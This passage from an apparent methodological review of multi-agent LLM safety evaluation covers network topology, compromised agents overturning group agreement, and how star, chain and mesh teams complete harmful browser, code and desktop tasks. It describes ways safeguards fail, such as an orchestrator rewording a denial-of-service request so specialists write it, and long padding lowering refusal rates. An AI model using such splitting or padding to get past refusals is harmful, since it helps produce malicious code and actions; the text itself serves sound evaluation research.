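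Agents based on GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agreed fastest on the complete network, followed by the network with hubs, the nearly uniform one and the uniform one. The networks' mean degrees follow the same order, so the effects of hubs and of extra links are again hard to tell apart. Comparing the complete and uniform networks avoids this problem, since neither has any spread in degrees. The density series described earlier also avoids it, and includes networks with 8 and 10 neighbours per agent. Comparing how fast agents agree on those networks and on the one with hubs would help separate the two effects.

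Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. For three of its word pairs, the order of the networks was completely reversed, and for three others the network made no detectable difference.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in agreement, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network and at every size. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. One was the choice between "tall" and "short" described earlier, and the other was between "she" and "he":

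| Population | "She" wins on the complete network | "He" wins on the uniform network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The effect of the network grows with population size here, so a study at one size could not describe it fully.

#### When partners keep changing

Two Llama word pairs, including "young" and "old", never led to agreement in complete populations of 1,000 or more. On the uniform and nearly uniform networks, every population choosing between "young" and "old" agreed, at all four sizes. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled partners before every meeting, none of these populations agreed. A different word pair still led to agreement under reshuffling, so reshuffling does not prevent agreement in general. Because each agent's number of neighbours stayed the same, the result is strong evidence that lasting partners made the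 difference.

Sparse networks didn't help much with the other pair, "more" and "less". On the uniform network, only 10% of populations of 1,000 agents reached agreement, and no larger populations did. The network with hubs didn't help much with either pair, with at most 7% of populations agreeing, which happened for "young" and "old" with 1,000 agents.

Reshuffling has this effect on the uniform network because, when partners change before every meeting, an agent's next partner is a random member of the population, whether the agent has four neighbours or 9,999. The equation for a complete population then applies, and it does not include the number of neighbours. So in this game, having few neighbours matters on a uniform network only because agents meet the same partners repeatedly. This argument would not hold for agents that read all their neighbours' messages every round, because agents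 with more neighbours would still have more to read.

Agreement was usually slower when agents kept the same partners. Across the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always ended in agreement on both kinds of network, reshuffling sped up agreement in 31, slowed it in 3 and made no difference in 8. The median time to agreement fell by 14%. Passaro and colleagues suggest that fixed neighbours can settle on a choice that conflicts with the rest of the population's.

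#### How many compromised agents overturn an agreement

As described earlier, Passaro and colleagues also looked for the smallest share of compromised agents that overturns an agreement in half of the runs. They ran each share 200 times. The table sets the figures for the network with hubs beside those for the nearly uniform one, as medians across all models, word pairs and directions of change:

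| Position of the compromised agents | Network with hubs | Nearly uniform network |
|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Fewest neighbours | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Comparing positions within one network is sound because only the position of the compromised agents changes. Random placement always required at least as many compromised agents as placing them where they had the most neighbours, and never more than placing them where they had the fewest. Comparing the two networks is less informative because they differ in both mean degree and spread.

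The results also vary widely around the medians. For agents with the most neighbours in the network with hubs, the mean is 9.0%, more than three times the median, so some agreements were much harder to overturn. Well-connected agents also take part in more meetings, so their advantage includes extra chances to speak. When the program picks a random link for each meeting, an agent with 50 neighbours takes part in ten times as many meetings, on average, as an agent with five.

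Whether sparse networks are easier to overturn depends on the model. The next table gives the median share of compromised agents, placed at random, needed to overturn the complete and uniform networks. The "preferred" word is the one that usually wins on the complete network.

| Model | Word to overturn | Complete | Uniform, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 16.6% | 12.2% |
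| GPT-4o | Other | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, tests on a complete network would make an agreement look more secure than it is on a sparse one, but for Llama's preferred words they would make it look less secure. Neither QwQ's preferred words nor Llama's other words show a consistent trend across the four networks.

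All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the game is very simple. The agents cannot argue, check a claim or notice that a partner never changes its answer. The effect of position is the most consistent result and the best candidate to test with current models. The percentages are unlikely to carry over to small teams, because one compromised agent in a team of eight already makes up 12.5% of it, almost five times the median share needed at the hubs.

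## Separate routing through an intermediary from the orchestrator's other jobs

The hubs in the naming game behave like every other agent and simply have more neighbours. In most agent products the hub is an orchestrator, and much of its work has nothing to do with its position in the graph. Besides splitting up the task and handing out the parts, a central orchestrator typically combines the results, handles exceptions and keeps track of overall progress, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). An evaluator who adds one to a team of four workers makes at least six changes at once:

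- The team has five agents instead of four.
- Every message passes through a hub. If the workers could previously message one another directly, six links become four.
- One agent divides the task and decides who does what.
- The same agent chooses what to pass on, and may summarise or reword it.
- It can check results, reject them or refuse the whole task. Kim and colleagues credit central checking with containing errors.
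- The workers usually see only their own parts of the task, not the original request.

Only the second change is mediation, which means passing messages through an intermediary. A seventh change is possible, since workers may or may not know that an orchestrator exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) studies that difference. If a team with an orchestrator does more harm than a team without one, any of the seven changes could be responsible.

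### A lone agent and twelve team designs in three environments

Hagag and colleagues, whose browser results appeared in the background section, ran the most detailed safety comparison of such teams. They tested a lone agent and twelve team designs on the same three collections of harmful requests, all written for single agents, and used the same scoring rules for each design. The collections cover 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 tasks on a desktop computer. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, so every refusal came from the model's own training.

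Three of the team designs use four specialists, each with its own tools. In the star, an orchestrator gives the specialists instructions one at a time. In the chain, the specialists work in a fixed order, and each receives the previous one's output. In the mesh, any specialist can hand work to any other. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's runs that ended in each outcome.

| Environment | Design | Refused while planning | Refused later | Harmful action, task unfinished | Harmful task finished |
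|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Lone agent | 75.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Browser | Star | 45.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 |
| Browser | Chain | 53.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| Browser | Mesh | 78.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Code | Lone agent | 84.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Code | Star | 25.6 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Code | Chain | 8.1 | 26.2 | 23.1 | 42.5 |
| Code | Mesh | 33.1 | 26.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Desktop | Lone agent | 68.2 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 4.5 |
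| Desktop | Star | 63.6 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Desktop | Chain | 65.9 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 15.9 |
| Desktop | Mesh | 70.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 13.6 |

The star finished more harmful tasks than any other setup in the browser, but the fewest of the three teams in the other two environments. It led the chain by 15 percentage points in the browser, and the chain led the mesh by 22 points in code. If each task is treated as an independent trial, the 95% intervals for these gaps are about 3 to 27 points and 12 to 32 points. The 3-point gap between the star and the mesh in code could easily be due to chance, and the desktop percentages represent only 2, 4, 7 and 6 tasks.

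In the browser, 53% of the star's runs and 41% of the chain's included some harmful action. Of those runs, the star finished the task in 58% and the chain in 39%. So the star's higher harm rate comes partly from refusing less often and partly from completing the task more often once it starts.

The mesh's weaker performance on browser tasks is unlikely to be the main reason it did little harm. It completed 81.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 97.6% for the star. But when the researchers let all the mesh agents see the team's full history, success on harmless tasks rose to 97.6%, while finished harmful tasks only went from 7% to 8%.

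#### Models that refuse reliably

Team design mattered much less for models that rarely comply with harmful requests. This table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks each model finished.

| Model | Lone agent | Star, 2 specialists | Star, 4 specialists | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
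| GPT-4o | 10 | 38 | 31 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 40 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 42 | 35 | 26 | 36 |

GPT-5.4 was also the only other model tested on code, where it finished 1.2% of harmful tasks in the chain and none in the star or mesh. The desktop environment is a partial exception. Of the 44 harmful tasks there, GPT-5-mini finished 2 working alone and 7 in the chain, and GPT-5.4 finished 5 working alone and 7 when an orchestrator passed its plan to a single executor. These counts are too small to show whether team design affects the stronger models.

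When a strong model's harm rates are near zero, they can differ only slightly between designs, so an evaluator needs harder tasks or many more runs to compare the designs.

#### What else differs between the star, chain and mesh

Hagag and colleagues aim to change one design choice at a time, and they label the topology comparison "roles fixed (orchestrator + specialists)". However, their appendix lists five agents in the star and only four in the chain and mesh, which have no orchestrator. Moving from star to mesh therefore removes an agent, adds direct links and lets whichever specialist is working choose the next step.

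The star and the mesh also differ in which agents see the original request. Every agent in the mesh can see the goal, but in the star, the software starts each specialist with an empty context that contains only the orchestrator's latest instruction. The specialist sees the original request only if the orchestrator pastes it in, and the researchers observed that orchestrators broke tasks down instead.

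The rows with different numbers of specialists have a similar problem, because the researchers divided the same tools among more agents. The table shows GPT-4o's results for teams with an orchestrator. "Refused" is the share of browser requests refused during planning, and the last three columns give the percentage of harmful tasks finished.

| Workers under the orchestrator | Team size | Browser tools | Refused | Browser | Code | Desktop |
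|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, given a general plan | 2 | All with one agent | 94 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| One, given a detailed plan | 2 | All with one agent | 90 | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| One, given a step at a time | 2 | All with one agent | 82 | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Two specialists | 3 | Click and fill; scroll and navigate | 40 | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Three specialists | 4 | Click and fill; scroll; navigate | 43 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
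| Four specialists | 5 | One each | 45 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |

As the number of specialists increased from two to four, harm fell in code, rose on the desktop, and fell then partly rose again in the browser. These changes reflect more than team size, because each added specialist also narrows another's job. An evaluator could isolate size by keeping the two-specialist division and adding a second copy of each specialist. Comparing four workers who have one tool each with four who have every tool would isolate the division of tools.

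The largest increase in the table, from 3% to 38% in the browser, occurs when two specialists replace a single worker that receives one step at a time. This adds only one agent, so dividing the tools is the more plausible cause, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

#### The task-visibility explanation

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the number of agents that can see the whole task matters a great deal. A mesh agent that reads the full request can refuse it, whereas a star specialist told to type an address into a field has no reason to. An agent late in a chain may read a specification that no longer sounds harmful. In a summary of the paper, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) say they cannot yet separate the effect of this mechanism from the effects of other differences between the environments.

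Some of the stage results fit the explanation well. In the browser star, 55% of requests got past planning, and the specialists then refused only 2 of those 55. In the code star, 74% got past planning and later refusals stopped 43% of them. A plausible reason is that code gives more away. In one of the published transcripts, the orchestrator described a denial-of-service program as an ordinary engineering job but kept the function's name, which states what the program does. (The specialists wrote it anyway.)

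Other results fit this explanation poorly. The orchestrator reads the full request in every star design, yet refusals during planning fell from 94% with one general-purpose worker to 45% with four specialists. Something about its job must therefore have changed its behaviour. It may matter that the orchestrator has to produce a plan in one version and the next small instruction in the other.

In code tasks, too, agents that saw the user's request were less cautious than a lone agent. GPT-4o refused 84% of these requests when planning alone but only 33% in the mesh. When the researchers gave specialists in the star the team's full history, the share of harmful tasks completed rose slightly, from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% in code. This last test is indirect because a history of actions and reasoning is not the same as the user's own words.

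The study shows that a team's design as a whole can change how much harm a given model does on the same requests. GPT-4o finished more harmful tasks in a team than alone in 27 of the 36 combinations of team design and environment, and fewer in 7. The results are also good evidence against any fixed ranking of star, chain and mesh, but they cannot show how much of the star's result comes from having a hub.

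### Crossing the hub with visibility of the request

To find that out, an evaluator can vary the hub and the visibility of the request independently. The experiment below uses four workers with fixed tools and a fifth member whose job changes. There are three ways to route messages:

- **Direct.** The workers message one another. The fifth member is an idle agent, which receives unrelated text and whose output nobody reads.
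- **Relay.** The workers can reach one another only through the fifth member, which forwards every message unchanged and keeps the sender's name on it.
- **Orchestrator.** The workers are again linked only to the fifth member, but it now reads the request, writes their instructions, edits or withholds messages, and can refuse.

The relay should be a simple program, because a language model told to copy text may shorten it, correct it or decline to pass it on. None of the three versions of the fifth member has tools, so it cannot add a harmful action of its own.

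The evaluator runs each version twice. In the "visible" runs, every worker's first input begins with the user's request, word for word. In the "hidden" runs, neutral text of the same length takes its place. The direct and relay versions have no orchestrator to divide the task, so the evaluator prepares one set of subtasks for each request in advance and uses it in all of their runs. The evaluator must do this for every request, including those an orchestrator would refuse, or the teams will face different tasks. All workers should also get the same description of the fifth member, so that knowing about an orchestrator does not become another difference.

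A final group of runs leaves out the idle agent, to check that the mere presence of a fifth member has no effect. Suppose this team of four, with the request visible, has a harm rate of 12%, and the other groups have the following rates (all numbers are invented).

| Routing | Request visible | Request hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with an idle agent | 12% | 30% |
| Relay | 13% | 31% |
| Orchestrator | 10% | 22% |

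Each effect is now a difference between two cells:

- Adding an idle agent changes harm by 12 − 12 = 0 points.
- Routing messages through a hub adds 13 − 12 = 1 point when the request is visible and 31 − 30 = 1 point when it is hidden.
- The orchestrator's other jobs change harm by 10 − 13 = −3 points when the request is visible and 22 − 31 = −9 points when it is hidden.
- Hiding the request adds 18 points with direct messages, 18 with a relay and 12 with an orchestrator.

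A typical published comparison would include only two of these seven conditions: an ordinary mesh of four agents that all see the request (12%), and a star whose specialists do not (22%). The natural conclusion would be that orchestrators make teams more dangerous. In these numbers the orchestrator's work makes the team safer, and the added harm comes from hiding the request. The 10-point gap breaks down as

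22 − 12 = 0 (idle agent) + 1 (hub) + 18 (hidden request) − 9 (orchestrator's jobs)

The breakdown depends on the order of the steps. If the evaluator introduces the orchestrator before hiding the request, the same gap is 0 + 1 − 3 + 12. Hiding the request then accounts for 12 points instead of 18, and the 6-point difference is the interaction between visibility and the orchestrator's jobs. It is better to report both versions. Interactions also need more data than simple differences. With 400 independent runs in each cell, the 95% interval around this interaction would be about ±7.5 points, so the experiment could not distinguish the interaction from zero.

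The relay's small effect should be expected. If the relay preserves the text, the sender's name and the timing, each worker reads what it would have read without a hub, even though the communication graph has changed from a mesh to a star. A large difference would suggest a fault in the set-up or an accidental change by the relay, such as a delay. Comparing the relay with the orchestrator is more informative because the graph is a star in both.

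If the orchestrator's jobs have a large combined effect, the evaluator can test them separately. Starting from the relay, the evaluator can switch on summarising, checking and task-splitting, alone and in combination, which gives eight versions of the fifth member, including the plain relay. Stage-by-stage outcomes may make some of these versions unnecessary. In the invented example, an orchestrator that refused 29% of requests outright and otherwise acted like the relay would lower harm from 31% to 22%, provided the refused requests were no riskier than the rest. If the recorded refusals while planning come to about 29%, the other jobs may account for little of the drop.

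### Wheels and circles in human groups

Psychologists began to study hubs experimentally in the late 1940s. *The effects of changes in patterns of communication* (Cohen, 1959) traces the work to Alex Bavelas of MIT, who asked whether one network could lead to better performance than others when all were adequate for the task. His student Harold Leavitt tested this with 100 MIT undergraduates in groups of five. Leavitt published his results in a well-known 1951 article and gave the full account in his thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949).

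The students sat around a table with partitions between them and passed written notes through slots that the experimenter could open or close. Each student had a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. Five groups worked in each of four networks, and each group did fifteen problems. The "circle" is a ring and the "wheel" is a star. In the "Y", the central person has three neighbours, one of whom is also linked to the fifth person.

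| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages for a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

Any group of n people needs at least 2(n − 1) messages for this task, with n − 1 to bring the information together and n − 1 to send out the answer. For five people, that is eight messages in any network, but the wheel was the only network in which every group achieved this minimum. The timings are weaker evidence. They varied so much that Leavitt did not consider them a real test of speed, and only the fastest solution times differed significantly between networks.

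Nobody appointed the person at the centre of the wheel as leader, but all five wheel groups ended up sending their information to that person, who worked out the answer and sent it back. They usually settled into this system by the fourth or fifth problem. Position alone created a decision-maker, whereas in Destefanis and Aste's experiment, a coordinator's title without a special position made no reliable difference. In the Y, the central person decided, while the neighbour who linked the fifth person to the rest only relayed information and answers.

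One wheel group also showed the risk of a hub. Its central member mistook the notes about symbols for answers and passed them on to everyone as answers. This held the group back for several problems before the mistake was discovered.

#### Limits on communication and difficulty in organising

Leavitt's groups had to find the symbol while also working out who should send what to whom. Hiltz (1975), in *Communications and Group Decision-Making*, points out that experimenters in this tradition did not tell the groups what their network looked like, suggest a procedure or give them time to agree on one. A circle might be slow because its links suit the task poorly, or because five people with equal positions take longer to settle on a system.

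Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon separated these explanations in 1955, in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*. They proposed that restricting communication hurts a group mainly "by handicapping their ability to organize themselves", and that groups would perform alike across networks once they had a good procedure. Hiltz reports that circle groups and groups with every link open found it harder to organise than wheel groups did. But among groups that had developed a two- or three-level hierarchy, average speed on the three fastest problems did not differ significantly between the networks.

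Later experiments gave the idea some support. Mulder found that circle groups that centralised their decisions were faster than wheel groups that did not. Burgess let four-person groups practise for far longer than Leavitt had. *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks* (Shane, 1976) reports that Burgess's wheel groups needed 200 to 300 problems to reach a steady speed and his circle groups needed 500 to 600, but that both reached similar speeds. A study that stopped after fifteen problems would have measured mostly the learning period.

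Language-model agents often begin each run with no memory of earlier ones, so a team may have to organise itself again. An evaluator can test how much this matters by giving half of the teams in each network a written procedure for who sends what to whom. If the procedure narrows the gap in harm between the networks, difficulty in organising was part of the cause. If the gap stays the same, the limits on communication are the more likely explanation.

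The advantage of a hub for human groups also depended on the task. Hiltz reproduces Marvin Shaw's 1964 tally of 18 experiments. Centralised networks were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple problems, such as finding a common symbol, but decentralised networks were faster in all 18 on complex ones, such as arithmetic and discussion problems. Shaw explained that the person at the centre becomes overloaded when there is more to handle.

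Cohen describes an experiment by Sidney Smith in which the task became harder partway through for the same groups. For fifteen rounds they had to find which plain-coloured marble they all held, and then the marbles became mottled and hard to describe. The wheel's speed advantage shrank until it was no longer significant. Circle groups made far fewer errors as they got used to the new marbles, but wheel groups did not improve. These results make it less surprising that GPT-4o's star did well in one environment and badly in another, though they don't explain it, because they concern speed and errors in people. They are also a reason to run the hub and visibility experiment on more than one kind of task.

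### Statistical mediation analysis

Guetzkow and Simon's hypothesis is about mediation in the statistician's sense, which differs from the passing of messages through an intermediary. A statistical mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Here the network affects how well a group organises, and organisation affects speed. Mediation analysis divides the total effect into an indirect part, which passes through the mediator, and a direct part, which does not. In the simplest version,

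total effect = direct effect + (effect of network on organisation × effect of organisation on speed)

Suppose that 90% of wheel groups and 50% of circle groups become organised, and that being organised saves 20 seconds. The indirect effect is then (0.9 − 0.5) × 20 = 8 seconds. If wheel groups are 10 seconds faster overall, the remaining 2 seconds are the direct effect.

The calculation is valid only under strong assumptions. The network must share no unmeasured cause with organisation or speed, which an experimenter can ensure by assigning groups to networks at random. Organisation and speed must also share no unmeasured cause. Random assignment does not ensure this, since a quick-witted group may both organise early and solve problems fast. The network must not affect any cause that organisation and speed share, for example by boring the people at the edge of a wheel. Organisation must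 come before the gain in speed. Finally, the simple product above requires that organisation saves the same amount of time in every network.

The human evidence fails on at least some of these points. Shane recounts Shaw's objection that the results showed only that organisation and efficiency were correlated, and notes that in a series of experiments by Schein, groups became efficient before they became organised. The same objection would apply to an agent study that let orchestrators decide how much of the request to reveal, then compared harm between workers who saw more and workers who saw less. An orchestrator may reveal less when a request is more harmful, so the request's harmfulness could explain both how much workers saw and how much harm resulted. If the evaluator randomly chooses which teams see the request, its harmfulness cannot influence who sees it.

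## Equalise tokens, messages and information, and check who talked to whom

Even when evaluators assign graphs at random, teams with denser graphs read more text, because an agent with more neighbours receives more messages. A denser graph therefore puts more text in each agent's context as well as giving errors more routes to spread. Evaluators count this text in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

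Suppose eight agents each send a 200-token message to every neighbour in each of three rounds. Every link carries one message each way per round, so the team reads

2 × number of links × 200 × 3 tokens

| Graph for eight agents | Messages read | Tokens read by the team | Tokens read by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 168 | 33,600 | 4,200 |
| Ring | 48 | 9,600 | 1,200 |
| Star | 42 | 8,400 | 4,200 for the hub, 600 for the others |

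The number of tokens a team writes depends on how the software delivers messages. If each agent writes one message per round and the software copies it to all neighbours, the team writes 4,800 tokens on every graph. If agents write to each neighbour separately, the team writes as many tokens as it reads. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes the second case, so each message uses about twice its length in tokens. If old messages stay in the context and agents reread them every round, the number of tokens read doubles on all three graphs, to 67,200 on the complete graph.

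Measured token counts fit this arithmetic. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B revise their answers to maths problems. In the third round, the team read 3,060 tokens per problem when agents saw only their own previous answers, and 15,812 when each also saw the other nine agents' answers. The increase of 12,752 tokens is close to the calculated maximum of 12,600, which assumes that each of the ten agents reads nine explanations of up to 140 tokens. The team wrote almost the same amount in both conditions, 2,336 and 2,428 tokens respectively.

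### Four budget rules

An evaluator cannot hold all of these quantities constant at once. Each rule below fixes one and lets others vary, and each supports a different claim.

| Rule | What stays fixed | What varies | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal total tokens | The team's spending | Each agent's share, and the number or length of messages | One design does less harm than another for the same spending |
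| Equal tokens per agent | Each agent's allowance | The team's total, and how much of an allowance goes on reading | Adding equally resourced agents changes harm |
| Equal rounds | The number of times each agent writes | Tokens and messages read | Changing the graph changes harm, extra reading included |
| Equal messages read | The number of messages each agent reads | Rounds, or how many colleagues each agent hears from | Arranging the links differently changes harm at the same reading load |

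Equalising total tokens can change how far an error travels. Agents in the complete graph read 33,600 tokens in three rounds, which is enough for ten rounds on the ring. A false claim on the ring travels at most three steps in three rounds, so it doesn't reach the agent opposite its source, but in ten rounds it can reach every agent.

Equal allowances have a different side effect in the star, where the hub has more to read than the other agents. If every agent has 5,000 tokens, the hub has 800 left for its own work after reading, and each of the others has 4,400. A star may do badly under this rule because its hub has too few tokens left.

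A fixed token total also halves each agent's share when the team doubles. With 48,000 tokens, eight agents get 6,000 each and sixteen get 3,000. On a complete graph, the tokens left after reading fall by more than half, because each agent also has more messages to read. In the team of eight, three rounds of reading take 4,200 of each agent's 6,000 tokens. In the team of sixteen, one round takes all 3,000, leaving none for a reply. A rise in harm could then come from agents having too few tokens to reason with, so a fixed total suits questions about spending but is a poor way to isolate the effect of team size.

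The unconnected team needs a budget too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with baselines, calculates how many independent answers cost as much as n agents debating for T rounds:

nT + (T − 1) × n(n − 1) × r

Here r is the fraction of one answer's total tokens that the agent writes, and each agent reads only the previous round's messages. In an experiment with five agents and three rounds, the debate used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. With the same r, ten agents would use as many as about 63. Whether teams come out ahead often depends on the baseline. In five published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, teams beat a single answer from a lone agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the baseline combined several answers.

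*PACE* credits a team with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources, and rules out a gain only if the baseline used no more resources than the team. This works for accuracy, since a good baseline can always leave spare tokens unused. The rule is harder to apply to harm, because extra tokens may help agents finish a harmful task. It is safer to run the unconnected team at two budgets, one below and one above the connected team's, and check whether the conclusion changes.

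*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) compares a three-role team with a lone agent in two ways, for a similar reason. The team did no better when both made the same number of model calls. When both made the same number of task attempts, the team had two to three times the compute but only tied with the lone agent.

Whatever the rule, the evaluator should record what agents used as well as what they were allowed. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) matched the number of thinking tokens they requested because they found the reported counts unreliable. When they requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single agent produced 138 visible words and a system working in sequential steps produced 527.

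### A ledger that charges the team for coordinating

Yang and Shi enforce a budget more strictly than most in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026). They simulate customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In the telecoms tasks, the customer can also operate the device under repair, which is why the benchmark is called "dual-control". Either a lone agent or a team of three built from the same model handles each conversation. The team has an orchestrator that talks to the customer, an agent that uses the database and a policy advisor.

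Each conversation has one ledger, and every token that any agent writes counts against it, including hidden reasoning and messages to other agents. The ledger works in four steps:

1. The lone agent handles all the tasks without a limit.
2. The researchers take the 75th percentile of its spending per conversation, separately for each model and type of business, and give the team four times that amount.
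3. The software checks the balance before every call, and tells the team to wrap up when little remains.
4. If the balance gets too low for another call, the conversation ends and the researchers score it as it stands.

Across 12 combinations of model and business, the team's success rate was lower than the lone agent's by a weighted average of 28 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 44). Of the 13 combinations that passed the study's mechanical checks, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one.

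The budget explains part of this. In one telecoms combination, the team scored 22 points below the lone agent with the limit and matched it without the limit, but spent 5.5 times as much as the lone agent typically did. Removing the limit barely changed the result in the two other combinations that were rerun. The researchers also gave a single agent the team's planning and reviewing steps under the same limit. In the first telecoms combination, this agent succeeded in 36% of conversations, compared with 12% for the team, so the extra steps alone did not cause the loss. However, the agent could see the definitions of the database tools, unlike the team's orchestrator.

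The measure closest to safety is how often an agent changed the database when it should not have. This happened in 55 of 1,950 conversations with the lone agent and 43 of 1,950 with the team, a difference that chance could explain. The team ran out of budget in 666 conversations. A team that stops early has fewer chances to do damage, so an evaluator who sets a hard limit should report how many runs reached it alongside the harm rate.

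Yang and Shi tested only a centralised team, arguing that other designs would need adaptations that could themselves explain the result. For instance, independent agents would each hold a separate conversation with the customer, and holding a debate between customer messages would add the effects of the debate procedure. The restriction is sensible, but it means the 28 points were measured on only one team design and cannot be attributed to network structure.

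Their ledger would also need to count the tokens agents read if it were used to compare graphs. It leaves these out because the lone agent in their pilot read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, and counting them would mostly have added duplicated instructions to the team's total. But in the eight-agent example, the complete graph, the ring and the star all have 4,800 written tokens and differ in how many tokens the agents read.

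### How message volume changes the spread of an error

The July 2026 paper *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* works out what a budget rule does to contagion. It defines R as the average number of agents to which one agent passes a false claim early on. If R is above 1, the claim tends to spread. When every agent has k neighbours, the two budget rules give

- fixed exposure per link: R = q × τ × k
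- fixed budget per sender: R = q × b

where q is the chance that an agent adopts a claim it receives, τ is the average exposure through each link and b is a sender's total exposure, shared among its neighbours. Under the first rule, doubling the number of neighbours doubles R. Under the second, the number of neighbours drops out.

The paper tests this with 21,000 simulated runs of 32 rule-based agents, where an outbreak means that at least seven agents adopt the claim. With q at two-thirds and fixed exposure per link, outbreaks rose from 26.6% of runs with 16 neighbours to 58.4% with 30. With a fixed budget per sender, R was 1.2 at every degree, and outbreaks ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% of runs. The graph had much less influence than with fixed exposure per link, but it still had some because R describes only the early spread.

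The six-agent experiment described earlier, which ran on the language model Grok 4.3, used only the first rule, so the number of immediate adopters rose with degree. If each sender had written to two neighbours on every graph, the average number of immediate adopters would have stayed at the ring's 0.67. The claim's final reach, unlike the number of immediate adopters, stopped rising at four neighbours. In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five.

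These figures confirm the mechanism but are weak evidence of how easily models believe one another, because Grok followed the reliability scores it was given. The study did not test a fixed sender budget on a language model. An evaluator who does should limit the number of messages rather than their length, because a claim stated in half as many words may be just as convincing.

### Padding, caps and sampled neighbours

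There are three common ways to equalise how much agents read, and each can create a new difference between the teams.

**Padding** adds irrelevant text for agents with few neighbours. To match the complete graph, each agent in the ring needs 3,000 extra tokens, and each outer agent in the star needs 3,600. The choice of padding matters. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 59.1% of questions correctly without padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also found losses with blank space, which may partly reflect the blanks themselves rather than length. The special tokens that software uses to fill out batches are no better. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found that they can weaken a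 model's safeguards when the software fails to hide them.

Padding can also change refusals directly. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added random tokens after harmful requests to single agents. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% (the paper gives both figures). That is far more padding than 3,000 tokens, but long-running teams can reach it. Padding before the request reduced performance less than padding after it.

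Padding should stay outside the messages, because longer messages are more persuasive. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), an agent's persuasion rate was 65.8% when its message included its reasoning, 62.3% when the reasoning was replaced with meaningless tokens of equal length, and 70.9% when it was replaced with a repeated conclusion. It is better to put neutral text in a separate block. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) does this by repeating a sentence about a moderator noting the time, until the block is as long as an argument.

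Padding equalises tokens but leaves the number of messages unequal. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models several items to process in one prompt. When the number of items stayed the same, more than doubling the length of each item hardly changed the success rate. Seven short messages may therefore be harder to handle than two long ones.

An evaluator can replace the missing messages with irrelevant ones, but still has to measure how many tokens each team uses. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave some agents nine explanations of unrelated problems, and these agents still read 30% fewer tokens than those in the debate, because explanations of the problem at hand were longer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched irrelevant messages to real ones by character count, but on one task the team with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens overall, partly because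 its agents wrote more in reply.

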